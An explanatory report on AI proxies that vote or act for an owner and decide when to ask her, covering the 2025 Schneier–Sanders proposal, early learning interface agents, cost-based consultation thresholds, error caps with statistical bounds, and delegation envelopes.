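# AI proxies that check back with their owners

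## What a proxy that checks back is

An AI proxy is an AI system that answers, votes or acts for one person, its owner, with that person's authority. A proxy that checks back guesses what the owner would choose, acts alone when it is sure enough of the guess, and asks the owner when it is not. With each answer, the proxy learns about the owner and the owner learns how good the proxy is. Writers on democracy have taken up the idea because citizens face far more public questions than they have time for. The mechanism is older, and its early versions sorted email and answered meeting invitations.

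### One ballot question

Suppose a city votes on raising its property tax slightly to keep the libraries open on Sundays. Marta, a resident, has a proxy with a record of her past votes and her answers to its earlier questions. She has told it to ask her whenever its confidence is below 85%.

1. The proxy guesses. Marta has twice backed library spending and once opposed a tax rise, so it predicts a yes and puts the chance that this is right at 72%.
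2. It compares 72% with 85% and asks. The question shows the guess: "You would probably vote yes on the library measure. Is that right?"
3. Marta says no. She likes Sunday opening but wants the money to come out of the existing budget. The proxy votes no.
4. The proxy revises its picture of her. It now gives more weight to where a measure's money comes from, and it lowers its confidence on other tax measures, so it will ask about more of them.
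5. Marta revises her picture of the proxy. She had thought it safe on city business generally, and now she trusts it less on taxes.

If the proxy had been 90% confident in step 1, it would have voted yes without asking Marta, and steps 3 to 5 would not have happened. Marta would find such a mistake only by reviewing votes the proxy had already cast, so the loop also needs occasional random checks.

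The terms below have fixed meanings. The examples assume that the library measure was one of twenty on the ballot.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The person for whom the proxy answers or acts | Marta |
| Proxy | An AI system with authority to answer, vote or act for one owner | The system that casts Marta's votes |
| Guess | The proxy's prediction of what the owner would answer or choose | "Yes" on the library measure |
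| Confidence | The probability the proxy assigns to its guess being right | 72% |
| Calibration | The match between confidence and how often guesses made with that confidence are right | Of 100 guesses made at 72%, about 72 are right |
| Consultation threshold | The confidence below which the proxy asks instead of acting | 85% |
| Check-back | A question to the owner before the proxy acts, with or without its guess shown | "You would probably vote yes. Is that right?" |
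| Tolerance | How much error the owner accepts in exchange for fewer questions | Marta accepts one wrong vote in twenty if she has to answer only six questions |
| Silent decision | A decision the proxy takes without asking | A yes to a bond for cycle lanes, at 93% |
| Silent error | A silent decision the owner would have made differently | Marta would have voted against the bond |
| Coverage | The share of questions the proxy settles by silent decision | 14 of 20 measures, or 70% |
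| Correction | The owner's statement that a guess or action was wrong, and what she wanted | "No, pay for it from the existing budget" |
| Audit | A check of a silent decision picked at random, to estimate the rate of silent errors | Marta reviews three of the 14 silent votes |

How well a threshold works depends on how well calibrated the proxy's confidence is. If the guesses it makes with 90% confidence are right only 70% of the time, Marta gets three times as many silent errors as she would expect, and she can't detect the problem from the threshold alone.

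### The proposal of 2025

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, described this loop in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from their book *Rewiring Democracy*. The proxy asks the voter for a position when it cannot confidently infer one from their past votes and conversations. It can also guess the voter's answer to a new policy question, "real or simulated", and check the guess with them. A wrong guess changes both the proxy's estimate of how often it needs to consult the voter and the voter's estimate of how reliable the proxy is. Each voter decides how often the proxy consults them, since people differ in how many wrong guesses they will tolerate.

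Simulated questions matter because real ballots are rare, and a proxy that learned only from them would get a handful of corrections a year. Simulated questions let the proxy practice without risking a real vote. They take up the owner's time, though, and people may answer them less carefully than they would vote.

The proposal to let owners set how often the proxy checks back is also ambiguous, because an owner might fix either the number of questions ("no more than five a month") or the error rate ("no more than one wrong vote in twenty"). She cannot choose both for a proxy of given quality, because each decision it makes without asking her has some chance of being wrong. Schneier and Sanders do not say which of the two she sets, how the proxy should compute its confidence, or where the threshold for asking should lie. The right threshold depends on how bad a wrong vote is for her compared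 with an interruption. Their proposal is a sketch, and they warn that it fails if the proxy leans towards the views of the company that built it, if someone hacks it, or if citizens who leave politics to it stop forming their own views.

Earlier versions of the idea lacked one part or another. César Hidalgo, who first proposed "augmented democracy" in 2018, wanted each citizen to have a digital twin that would predict their vote on bills before parliament. In *Augmented Democracy*, he says people would correct their twin when it predicted wrongly, but the experiments would be unofficial and non-binding, and he leaves open how often to "ping" users. Five years later, in *AI and Lossy Bottlenecks*, Schneier imagined a pocket device that continually votes in its owner's name, but he did not yet have it check back with the owner. Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, gave each citizen an AI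 delegate whose owner decides how much freedom it has and when to step in. In the 2025 proposal, the proxy's errors also affect how often it asks its owner.

A public website now runs something close to such a proxy. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes how the site's AI agents take part in debates for absent users. Each user sets a schedule, called a "heartbeat", on which the agent looks through the open debates and joins those for which it judges its memory of the user sufficient. A weekly email shows the user the recent action that a language model scored as most likely to misrepresent them. In this autonomous mode, the user can object to and correct what the agent has said, but the agent does not check back, in the sense used here, before it speaks.

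### Learning interface agents

Pattie Maes and Robyn Kozierok of the MIT Media Laboratory had built the central part of the loop more than thirty years earlier. Their paper *Learning Interface Agents* (1993) describes programs that watch the user to learn how to handle mail and calendars the way a personal assistant does. At the time, either users wrote the rules themselves, which took insight and effort that most did not have, or engineers built in a large body of knowledge, which was expensive and did not adapt to the individual.

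The agent stored every situation together with what the user did in it. A situation was a list of features: for a mail message, the sender, the recipients, the words in the subject line, whether the user had read it, and so on. When a new message arrived, the agent measured its distance from each stored one, feature by feature. Two values of a feature lay close together if the user had tended to do the same thing in both cases, and a feature carried more weight if its value had predicted the user's actions well in the past. The agent then took the few nearest cases (five, in the meeting scheduler) and gave each candidate action a score:

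$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_{s \in S_a} \frac{1}{d_s}$$

Here $S_a$ is the set of those nearest cases where the user took action $a$, and $d_s$ is the distance from the new situation to case $s$. The action with the highest score became the guess.

Michael Fleming and Robin Cohen of the University of Waterloo later worked through an awkward example in *Interactive Interface Agents as Recommender Systems*. A message arrives from David Fleming with the subject "Hockey pool", and the user files David's messages in one folder and hockey messages in another. The two nearest messages from David are at distances of 0.8714 and 0.8892, and the two nearest about hockey are at 0.9086 and 0.9090. Adding the reciprocals of these distances gives 2.272 for the David folder and 2.201 for the hockey folder, so the David folder wins narrowly.

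To catch such cases, the agent computed a confidence for each guess by multiplying two factors. The first was high when the nearest case supporting the guess was much closer to the new situation than the nearest case pointing to another action, and more of the close cases supported the guess. The second was the fraction of the consulted cases that were close to the new situation, so confidence was low when the agent had little relevant experience, even if the few close cases agreed.

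The user set two thresholds on this number, a lower "tell-me" threshold and a higher "do-it" threshold. The agent did nothing if the number was below the tell-me threshold. If the number was between the two, the agent suggested its guess, which the user could accept or ignore. If it was above the do-it threshold, the agent acted without approval and kept a log that the user could inspect. Each kind of action had its own thresholds, so a user could require more confidence before the agent did something hard to reverse. In this report's terms, the do-it threshold is the consultation threshold, and a suggestion is a check-back that shows the agent's guess.

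Maes and Kozierok's agent also learned from its mistakes, by storing the right action as a new example, and from hypothetical cases that the user made up to teach it. In the simulated policy questions of 2025, the proxy instead poses the case and the owner answers.

Doing nothing is harmless for mail, because the message stays in the inbox, but in an election it amounts to abstaining. Fleming and Cohen objected to the gap even for mail, since an ambiguous message would sit there until the user noticed that the agent had given up. They added a third setting, a "bother" threshold. When two actions scored about equally, their agent would weigh how close the scores were, how important the actions were and how often it had interrupted lately, and then either open a dialogue or put the question in a box for the user to look at later. They did not test this design. The MIT group had tried a different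 remedy. According to MIT News, its agents could use a bulletin board to ask other users' agents what they would do. That is sensible for filing mail, but a voting proxy that did it would be casting its owner's vote according to other people's preferences.

The evidence from the prototypes was encouraging but thin. The mail agent learned to sort messages into the user's mailboxes and to mark which ones needed a reply. Kozierok and Maes (1992) reported fuller results in *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings*. They tested seven calendar agents on several months' worth of meeting requests, using simulated people. They invented a group around a professor, her director and six students, mostly modelled on real colleagues, gave each a timetable and preferences, and wrote the responses to fit. The agents' first five guesses were close to random, but wrong predictions then became much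 rarer. Confidence in correct predictions began to rise, while confidence in wrong ones stayed low.

A check-back design needs that last pattern, because a threshold can separate good guesses from bad only if the two get different confidence scores. But the simulated users were more consistent than people are, and Maes and Kozierok expected agents to learn more slowly from real users. The confidence was also a similarity score between 0 and 1, and nothing ensured that guesses scored 0.8 would be right 80% of the time. To deal with this, Kozierok and Maes planned to show each user a graph of the agent's past guesses, right and wrong, plotted by confidence, so that the user could roughly check the agent's calibration and pick thresholds by eye.

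The 1993 paper limits its approach to tasks that involve a lot of repetition and that different users handle differently. The assumption of repetition transfers badly to politics. Messages from the same mailing list arrive every day, but a measure to fund Sunday opening through property tax may come up only once in Marta's life. Her proxy has to rely on more abstract similarities to earlier questions, which are easier to get wrong.

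### Three reasons to ask

So far, the proxy has checked back because it was unsure what its owner wanted. It can also check back for two other reasons, which would remain even if it had a better model of its owner.

A proxy may need to check back because it lacks permission. Suppose Marta has authorised her proxy to vote on city measures, and the library campaign now invites residents to sign a public letter. The proxy is 97% sure that she would sign, but it should still ask, because she hasn't authorised it to sign letters for her. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a set of test scenarios for AI agents, explicitly distinguishes lacking permission from lacking information. An agent may need permission even when it knows every fact, as when a user asks it to clean up a folder and it is about to delete a file permanently instead of moving it to the trash.

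Or the proxy may lack a fact. Pochampally's example is an agent that finds two files called final_report.pdf and cannot tell which one the user means. Marta's proxy might not know whether she has moved house, and so which district she votes in. Even a perfect model of her opinions would not tell it. If the missing fact is on record elsewhere, the proxy should look it up before asking her.

Even if the proxy is 99% sure that Marta would say yes, it still needs her permission. Asking may seem to waste her time, and human assistants act on presumed consent every day, but they do so within a role that somebody gave them. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines a mandate as a record that the principal creates by an act of authorisation and can revoke. A prediction is the proxy's work, so it cannot replace that act, however accurate it is. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*,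 Low and Duys acknowledge the same worry about their own platform, that working out a person's preferences does not give an agent that person's authority to act.

None of this requires Marta to approve every vote. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) points out that institutions delegate by ratifying rules, and it proposes a "delegation envelope." The agent acts freely inside the envelope, asks at the boundary, and escalates or abstains outside. Where the boundary is blurred, the agent must estimate the probability that an action falls within the envelope, and the probability required can only rise with the severity of the action. Prediction helps here, but the agent is predicting how far a permission Marta has already given extends, not whether she would be glad to give a new one. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) adds that consent to one domain does not carry over to another, and that a delegation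 staying in place does not prove continuing consent.

The distinction changes what the owner's settings should control. If Marta lowers her threshold from 85% to 70%, her proxy should ask her less often what she thinks, but just as often where she lives and whether it may sign her name.

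## How to set the threshold for asking

Marta still needs a reason to set her threshold at 85% rather than 70% or 95%. She can express her tolerance for mistakes by saying how bad a wrong vote is compared with being asked a question, or by capping the share of the proxy's decisions made without asking that turn out wrong. These give the proxy different instructions, and the cap can allow mistakes that the comparison would not.

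### Weighing a question against a mistake

Write $p$ for the proxy's confidence, $L$ for the owner's loss if the proxy acts on a wrong guess, and $c$ for what one question costs her. A silent decision is wrong with probability $1-p$, so its expected loss is $(1-p)L$. A question costs $c$ whether or not the guess was right. Assume for now that her answer is always correct. The proxy should then ask when

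$$(1-p)L > c, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p < 1-\frac{c}{L}.$$

The consultation threshold is therefore $1-c/L$. Only the ratio $c/L$ matters, so Marta can say how many questions she would answer to prevent one wrong vote instead of valuing her votes and time in money. If she would answer twenty, $c/L$ is 0.05 and the threshold is 0.95. Her 85% threshold implies a ratio of 0.15, or fewer than seven questions per wrong vote. If a question bothered her as much as a wrong vote, the threshold would be zero and the proxy should never ask.

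The rule comes from pattern recognition. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits the cost-based version to Chow, who in 1970 considered a classifier that may "reject" an uncertain case, for a penalty, instead of labelling it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) places an agent's decision to ask within an older problem, the value of information, which goes back to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. The problem is to decide how much it is worth to reduce uncertainty before acting. A correct answer from Marta removes an expected loss of $(1-p)L$, so the proxy should ask her only if the loss from asking is no greater than that.

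Suppose Marta's proxy faces 200 questions over a few years. It is 98% confident on 100 of them, 85% on 60 and 60% on the remaining 40, and these figures are accurate. With a threshold of 95%, it decides the first 100 without asking her, with 2 expected errors, and asks about the rest. If Marta considers being asked a question one-twentieth as bad as a wrong vote, the 2 errors and 100 questions are together as bad as 7 wrong votes. Asking about everything would be as bad as 10 wrong votes, and asking about nothing would be as bad as 27.

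The cost of a question varies. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) calculates how long a proxy should search for a missing fact before asking. Another search is worthwhile if it costs less than the chance of success multiplied by what success would save. In a worked example, the proxy asks at once when submitting a question costs 1.5 units or less, after one failed search when it costs 3, after three when it costs 8, and after six when it costs 60. The rule undervalues early questions because it ignores what an answer teaches the proxy about later ones.

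An owner might prefer to fix the number of questions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) combines such a limit with a measure of how much task reward a user would give up to avoid one unit of demand on her attention. If Marta allows 50 questions out of the 200, the proxy should ask about the guesses most likely to be wrong, which are all 40 in the bottom group and 10 from the middle. It then decides the other 50 middle questions silently and makes 7.5 errors on them, plus 2 in the top group. By setting this limit, Marta implicitly accepts a 15% chance of a wrong vote to avoid a 51st question, just as she would with a threshold of 85%.

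### Owners who miss wrong guesses

Marta's answer will not always be correct, especially if the proxy shows her its guess and she approves it without much thought. Let $q$ be the share of wrong guesses she catches. Asking now costs $c$ and still leaves an expected loss of $(1-p)(1-q)L$ from the wrong guesses she lets through. The proxy should ask only when

$$(1-p)L > c + (1-p)(1-q)L, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p < 1-\frac{c}{qL}.$$

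At $c/L = 0.05$, the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.90 if the owner catches only half of the proxy's mistakes. The proxy should therefore ask a careless owner less often, because each question takes her the same effort but prevents half as much harm.

In the example, a threshold of 0.90 selects the same 100 questions, so the proxy behaves as before and the expected number of silent errors is still 2. But 25 of its guesses on those questions are wrong (9 in the middle group and 16 in the bottom one), and Marta approves 12 or 13 of them. An audit of silent decisions would not find these errors. If she caught fewer than a third of wrong guesses, asking about the middle group would no longer be worthwhile. If she caught a tenth or fewer, the threshold would be 50% or less, and the proxy might as well stop asking, since its guess on a yes-or-no question always has at least a 50% chance of being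 right.

She may also overturn correct guesses. If she does this to a share $r$ of them, the threshold becomes $(q - c/L)/(q + r)$. With $q$ at 0.5 and $r$ at only 0.05, the threshold is 0.82, and the proxy should now decide the middle group without her. Such a small error rate matters this much because most of the guesses she sees are right, so she has many more chances to spoil a guess than to repair one.

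How many wrong guesses people catch is an empirical question, and the proxy has some influence over it through how it asks. Suppose an open question, with no guess shown, takes Marta effort equivalent to 0.08 of a wrong vote instead of 0.05, but she always answers it correctly. Its expected loss is then 0.08. If the proxy instead shows her a guess with 60% confidence and she catches half of the mistakes, the expected loss is 0.05 plus half of 0.40, or 0.25, which is about three times as high.

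### Acting, asking or doing nothing

An agent can also do nothing. Eric Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* gave the decision theory for choosing between acting, asking and doing nothing, using a Microsoft Research system called LookOut as an example. LookOut read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability $p$ that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted this, or do nothing.

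Each option has one value if the user wants the service and another if not, so its expected value is a straight line in $p$. At any $p$ the system picks the highest line. In the usual case the lines cross so that doing nothing is best at low probabilities, asking is best in the middle and acting is best at the top, which gives two thresholds. In the simplest version, failing to provide a wanted service loses $M$, an unwanted action loses $L$, and a question costs $c$ either way. Doing nothing has an expected loss of $pM$, and the system should ask when

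$$\frac{c}{M} < p < 1-\frac{c}{L}.$$

The upper limit again comes from the cost rule. If questions are burdensome enough, the lower limit exceeds the upper one and the system should never ask.

This fits an optional action, such as adding Marta's name to a petition, better than it fits a ballot. On a simple count, a wrong vote takes one vote from her side and gives one to the other, while an abstention only takes one away, so abstaining does half as much harm. Guessing is then better than abstaining whenever the guess is even slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Marta might still prefer no vote to one she never endorsed. If so, $L$ should include the separate harm of a vote cast against her will.

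Horvitz's thresholds changed with the situation. If the user was deep in another task, an unwanted action did more harm, so the threshold for acting went up. If the user was in a hurry, failing to help did more harm, so the threshold went down. Timing mattered as well. Horvitz recorded how long several users read a message before they called up the scheduling service, and found that they wanted more time with longer messages, up to a point. LookOut came with default values, and users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz noted that a threshold someone sets directly still implies a set of values, which is why a value could be calculated from Marta's 85%.

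### A cap on silent errors

Marta may find it easier to say that no more than one silent vote in twenty should be wrong. Selective prediction is the study of systems that answer only when they are likely to be right. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definitions. It compares coverage, the share of cases the system answers, with selective risk, the error rate on those cases. For a proxy, selective risk is the silent error rate. Lowering the threshold step by step traces a risk-coverage curve. For the 200 questions, the silent error rate is 2% at 50% coverage, 6.9% at 80% and 13.5% at full coverage.

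With a 5% cap, the proxy should raise coverage as far as the cap allows. The limit can be tracked as a running balance, following the arithmetic in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026). Every right silent decision adds 0.05 and every wrong one subtracts 0.95, and the cap holds as long as the balance is not negative. The top group adds 4.9 and subtracts 1.9, which leaves 3. Each decision from the middle group subtracts a net 0.10 on average, so the proxy can take 30 of them. It then makes 6.5 expected errors in 130 silent decisions, exactly 5%.

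| Policy | Silent decisions | Questions to Marta | Expected silent errors | Silent error rate | Total cost in wrong votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about everything | 0 | 200 | 0 | none | 10 |
| Cost rule, threshold 0.95 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 2% | 7 |
| 5% cap | 130 | 70 | 6.5 | 5% | 10 |
| Threshold 0.85 | 160 | 40 | 11 | 6.9% | 13 |
| Ask about nothing | 200 | 0 | 27 | 13.5% | 27 |

The total assumes that Marta answers correctly and that 20 questions are as bad for her as one wrong vote. On those assumptions, the cap leaves her worse off, because it saves her 30 questions, equivalent to 1.5 wrong votes, but adds 4.5 wrong votes. She does no better than if the proxy had asked about everything.

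Because the cap applies to the average error rate, easy questions can offset frequent errors on harder ones. Each of the 30 extra decisions has a 15% chance of being wrong, three times the rate Marta had in mind. If the middle group consists of tax measures, about one in seven of the tax votes the proxy casts without asking her goes against her wishes, while the overall error rate stays at 5%. More easy questions make this worse. With another 100 at 98% confidence, the proxy can decide all 60 middle questions without asking, with 13 expected errors in 260 decisions, even though it understands her views on taxes no better than before.

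The owner can protect herself by setting a separate cap for each topic or by requiring a minimum confidence for every decision the proxy makes without asking. A minimum is simpler and amounts to using the cost rule alongside the cap. Checking separate caps requires enough past answers on each topic, and one person produces answers slowly.

A plain threshold can't admit exactly 30 of 60 questions that share the same confidence, because it admits either all of them or none. The proxy could pick 30 at random or report its confidence in finer steps. Real systems have this problem because a language model that states its confidence in words tends to reuse a few round numbers. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that such coarse figures produced plateaus in the achievable accuracy, which limited how precisely one could control the risk.

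### Choosing the threshold from past answers

The example assumed that the proxy's confidence was accurate. It is safer to use the proxy's past accuracy and leave a margin in case that record was partly luck. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) describes a procedure of this kind for question answering. Applied to a proxy, it has five steps.

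1. Collect questions for which the owner's real answer is known. For each, record the proxy's confidence and whether its guess was right.
2. Fix a list of $K$ candidate thresholds before looking at the results.
3. For each candidate, count the $n$ questions that the proxy would have decided silently and the $k$ of those it would have got wrong.
4. Compute an upper confidence bound, a rate that the true silent error rate is unlikely to exceed given these counts.
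5. Among the candidates whose bound is within the cap, choose the one with the highest coverage. If there is none, ask about everything.

The simpler of their two bounds uses Hoeffding's inequality. With an allowed failure probability of $\gamma$, it is

$$\frac{k}{n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\gamma)}{2n}}.$$

The other, the Clopper-Pearson bound, uses the exact binomial distribution and is usually tighter when errors are rare. Suppose the record contains 100 questions like those in the top group and the proxy got 2 wrong. The observed error rate is 2%, within a 5% cap. But a proxy with a true error rate of 6.2% would make two or fewer mistakes in 100 about one time in twenty, so the 95% Clopper-Pearson bound is 6.2%. The Hoeffding bound is 14.2%. Both bounds exceed the cap, so the proxy has to ask about every question, even those in the top group. With 4 errors in 200, the Clopper-Pearson bound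 falls to 4.5% and the proxy can start deciding by itself.

Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one will look good by chance. Dong and Shinnou's proof accounts for this by dividing the total allowed failure probability $\delta$ by the number of candidates. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) does the same with 101 thresholds and a total failure probability of 5%. For the record with 2 errors in 100, that correction raises the exact bound from 6.2% to 11.5%.

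A less conservative approach is to test the thresholds in a fixed order. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, starts with the strictest threshold, relaxes it step by step and stops at the first failure, so each test can use the full 5%. Dong and Shinnou cite this method to justify using the undivided $\delta$ in their implementation, but their printed algorithm continues after a failure and keeps the last threshold that passes, a version their proof does not cover.

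Their experiments used seven open language models and two sets of questions, which they split at random 100 times into one half for choosing the threshold and one half for testing it. The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, got 16.8% of the commonsense questions wrong overall. With the exact bound and a 5% cap, it answered 66% of them and was wrong on 4.4% of those. The Hoeffding bound gave no acceptable threshold in 19 of the 100 splits, and in the others the model answered only 45% on average. For Vicuna-7B, which was wrong 41% of the time, neither bound gave an acceptable threshold in any split. These models are small and by now old, and the questions had known answers, so the results are weak evidence of how well a current model could predict Marta, but they do give an idea of how much the safety margin reduces coverage.

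In Dong and Shinnou's tests, the procedure found an acceptable threshold for Vicuna-13B under the 5% cap in only 14 of the 100 splits, and the average test error in those 14 was 5.5%. This result deserves more attention than they give it. The guarantee allows it because it limits how often the procedure returns a bad threshold across all attempts, and here most attempts return no threshold. A proxy that almost never qualifies will tend to do so by luck, so an owner who keeps rerunning the test until the proxy passes should trust the result less.

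Leaving out the safety margin is worse. Earlier work proposed taking the lowest threshold at which the observed balance is still good enough, with a small fixed buffer, but Wang and colleagues constructed an exact counterexample in which that rule breaks the cap. As the threshold falls, the observed balance moves up and down with each right or wrong guess, and the rule picks the lowest threshold at which the balance happens to be good enough. Their alternative starts from a threshold with a proven margin and extends coverage only a limited distance beyond it.

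Even their guarantee holds only on average over repeated draws of past and future questions. A company with a million users might accept that, because some users' safe thresholds would offset others' unsafe ones. Marta has only one proxy, so a promise that her own threshold is safe with 95% probability would serve her better.

### What the guarantee assumes

Both kinds of promise assume that past and future questions are exchangeable, meaning that they come from the same source and their order carries no information. They also assume that the model stays the same after the test. A voting proxy may not meet either assumption. Next year's ballot may contain subjects that Marta has never voted on, and a proxy that learns from corrections changes slightly with each one.

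The proxy's record is also skewed toward low-confidence questions, because those are the ones it asks Marta about, and it learns her real answer mainly by asking. Setting a threshold at 0.95 requires knowing how often the proxy is right above 0.95, where it never asks. Random audits can supply Marta's answers in that range. Without them, the proxy would never collect the 200 high-confidence answers that the exact bound requires. The provider could pool answers from many owners, but then the cap would hold for the average owner and might fail for someone with unusual views.

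Kotte tested what happens when the questions change, using six open models on extraction, classification and question answering. When he chose a threshold on one dataset and applied it to another where the model's overall error rate was above the cap, the system exceeded the cap in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the threshold after each observed error did not help at any of seven step sizes. A monitor that had the correct answer to every question correctly certified none of the 16.

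Kotte also gives a limit that no choice of threshold can beat. If the proxy would be wrong on a share $\mu$ of all questions and the cap is $a$, it must ask about at least

$$\frac{\mu-a}{1-a}$$

of them. Marta's proxy would be wrong on 27 of 200, or 13.5%, so under a 5% cap it has to ask about at least 9%, which is 18 questions. It would reach that minimum only if it knew exactly which guesses were wrong. In the example it asks 70, and the other 52 are the price of not knowing.

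Better calibration would not necessarily reduce that number. A proxy that gave 86.5% confidence to all 200 guesses would be perfectly calibrated, since 173 of them are right, but any threshold would make it ask about all of them or none. Luo and colleagues note that calibration and selective prediction have different aims. For selective prediction, the confidence figures may be wrong as long as right guesses rank above wrong ones. That ranking is enough for a cap learned from past answers, but the cost rule requires accurate probabilities because it compares $1-p$ with $c/L$.

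### Overconfidence

Suppose the proxy is still 98% confident on its top 100 questions but is right on only 90% of them. It still decides them without asking, and makes 10 errors instead of 2. Under the cost rule it should have asked about every one, because Marta would answer a question to avoid a 5% chance of error, and the chance here is 10%. If the proxy applies the 5% cap by trusting its stated confidence, it also decides the 30 middle questions, as before, and makes 14.5 errors in 130 decisions, a rate of 11%.

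Choosing the threshold from past answers protects against overconfidence already present in those answers, but not against overconfidence that appears only on new subjects. In Kotte's tests, the models' average reported confidence ranged from 74% to 97%, while their error rates ranged from 3% to 80%. They were most overconfident where they made the most mistakes. The tasks had objective answers, so the figures may differ for predicting a person's opinions.

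Raising the threshold for everything is a crude remedy, because a proxy is rarely equally overconfident about every subject. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of data. Suppose half of the 100 votes in the top group concern libraries, where the proxy is right 98% of the time, and half concern taxes, where it is right 82% of the time. With a stricter threshold for taxes, the proxy asks about those 50 votes and makes one error on average on the library votes. Its questions and errors together are then the equivalent of 3.5 wrong votes, compared with 5 if it asks about all 100 and 10 if it decides them all without asking.

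### Stakes and reversibility

Even if the proxy's confidence were perfectly calibrated, one threshold would not suit every decision, because $L$ varies. If a wrong answer to a neighbourhood survey is as bad for Marta as being asked four questions, the threshold is 0.75. If a wrong answer on a ballot measure is as bad as twenty questions, it is 0.95. For a thirty-year bond, where a wrong answer is as bad as two hundred questions, it is 0.995, so the proxy should ask even at 98% confidence. Maes's agent already let users set thresholds for each kind of action. In *Personalizing user–agent interaction*, Schiaffino and Amandi (2005) complained that agents commonly used one fixed pair of thresholds for every action and situation. They built an agent that learned from a user's reactions when to make a suggestion, give a warning or keep quiet.

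Reversibility enters through the same $L$. If Marta notices a mistake in time with probability $d$ and undoing it costs her $U$, the expected loss from a wrong action is

$$dU+(1-d)L.$$

Suppose an uncorrected mistake would be as bad for the owner as answering twenty questions. If she notices it 80% of the time ($d = 0.8$) and fixing it is as much trouble as answering two questions, the expected loss is equivalent to 5.6 questions and the threshold drops from 0.95 to 0.82. An undo button that she never looks at doesn't lower the threshold, because $d$ is then zero.

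Practical guidance tends to use a simpler rule. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises that irreversible actions always warrant approval and reversible ones generally do not. This is a sensible default for deleting files or making purchases, but it requires approval even when an irreversible mistake would be small. A voting proxy that followed it would have to ask about every ballot measure, since a counted vote can't be taken back, and so would be of little use to someone with too many votes to cast.

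The delegation envelope of *Toward a Science of Intent* offers a graded alternative. An action $a$ of severity $R(a)$ lies inside it if

$$\Pr[\text{task}\wedge\text{evidence}\wedge\text{method}\wedge\text{authority}]\ \ge\ \tau(R(a)),$$

where $\tau$ never falls as severity rises. The four conditions are that the agent has understood the task, relies on admissible evidence, uses a permitted method and has the authority to act. All of them have to hold together, which is more demanding than it looks. If the agent is 98% sure of each and they are independent, it is only 92% sure of all four, too low for a threshold of 0.95.

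The framework does not specify the shape of $\tau$. The cost rule gives one candidate, $1-c/R$, if we measure severity as the loss from a wrong action. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives a fuller account, subtracting separate penalties for interruption, questions, wrong or reversed actions, and loss of privacy. However, it keeps authority out of this trade-off. For example, Marta's proxy may not sign the public letter without asking her.

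An envelope for a travel agent, for example, might cover rebooking a trip after a meeting moves. If the flight is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than 200, the agent may hold a seat and draft a message to the traveller without asking. If the increase is close to the limit, it asks. It may not buy a ticket outside these limits or change an international itinerary without approval. Holding a seat is a useful intermediate step because it secures most of the benefit and is still easy to undo. The framework is conceptual, and nobody has yet tested whether agents with such envelopes make fewer serious mistakes.

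It does deal with a problem that every threshold so far has missed. Steps that are each permitted can combine into something that is not. For example, a person may be allowed to draft payments and to approve them, but not to do both for the same payment. The cost rule treats each decision separately and assumes that the total loss is just the sum of the individual losses. If Marta lets her proxy give $10 to a campaign without asking, it could do so a hundred times and be well above its threshold each time, so she also needs a limit on the total.

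## What corrections can teach the proxy and its owner

When Marta corrects the proxy, they both learn something about each other, but she can only correct mistakes she sees. Check-backs show her the guesses the proxy made with low confidence. If the proxy is confident of something false about her, it doesn't ask, so she doesn't correct it and it stays confident.

### The missing answers

Learning theorists study a closely related problem called "apple tasting". A learner predicts whether each apple is good or bad and tastes only the ones it predicts are good, so it never finds out which of the rejected apples were good. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) show in *Apple Tasting* that when some rule available to the learner fits every apple, the expected number of mistakes over $T$ apples stays constant, grows like $\sqrt{T}$ or grows like $T$, depending on how rich the set of possible rules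 is. The $\sqrt{T}$ case doesn't occur with full feedback, so missing feedback alone can turn a fixed number of mistakes into a growing one.

Choosing the order of the questions helps somewhat. For learners that can do this, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, found a fourth case, in which mistakes grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of apples. But if no rule fits perfectly, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best rule still grows roughly like the square root of the number of apples, or faster. A proxy can choose the order of its simulated questions but not of real ballots, and a simple rule is unlikely to fit all of Marta's votes.

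*Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner in almost exactly the proxy's situation, since it gets the right answer only when it declines to decide. The paper compares the learner with the rule that, in hindsight, would have asked least often while making no mistakes. Over $T$ cases, for any $\mu$ between 0 and 1, the learner can keep its mistakes to about $T^{\mu}$ if it asks about $T^{1-\mu}$ more questions than that rule, and no method can improve on how these amounts grow with $T$. Over 10,000 cases, ignoring constants and logarithms, it could make 100 mistakes and ask 100 extra questions, or make 10 mistakes and ask 1,000.

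If the proxy checks a random 1% of 10,000 confident guesses with its owner, it asks 100 extra questions, and a false belief about the owner causes 100 errors on average before a check exposes it. If it checks 10%, it asks 1,000 extra questions, and the false belief causes 10 errors on average.

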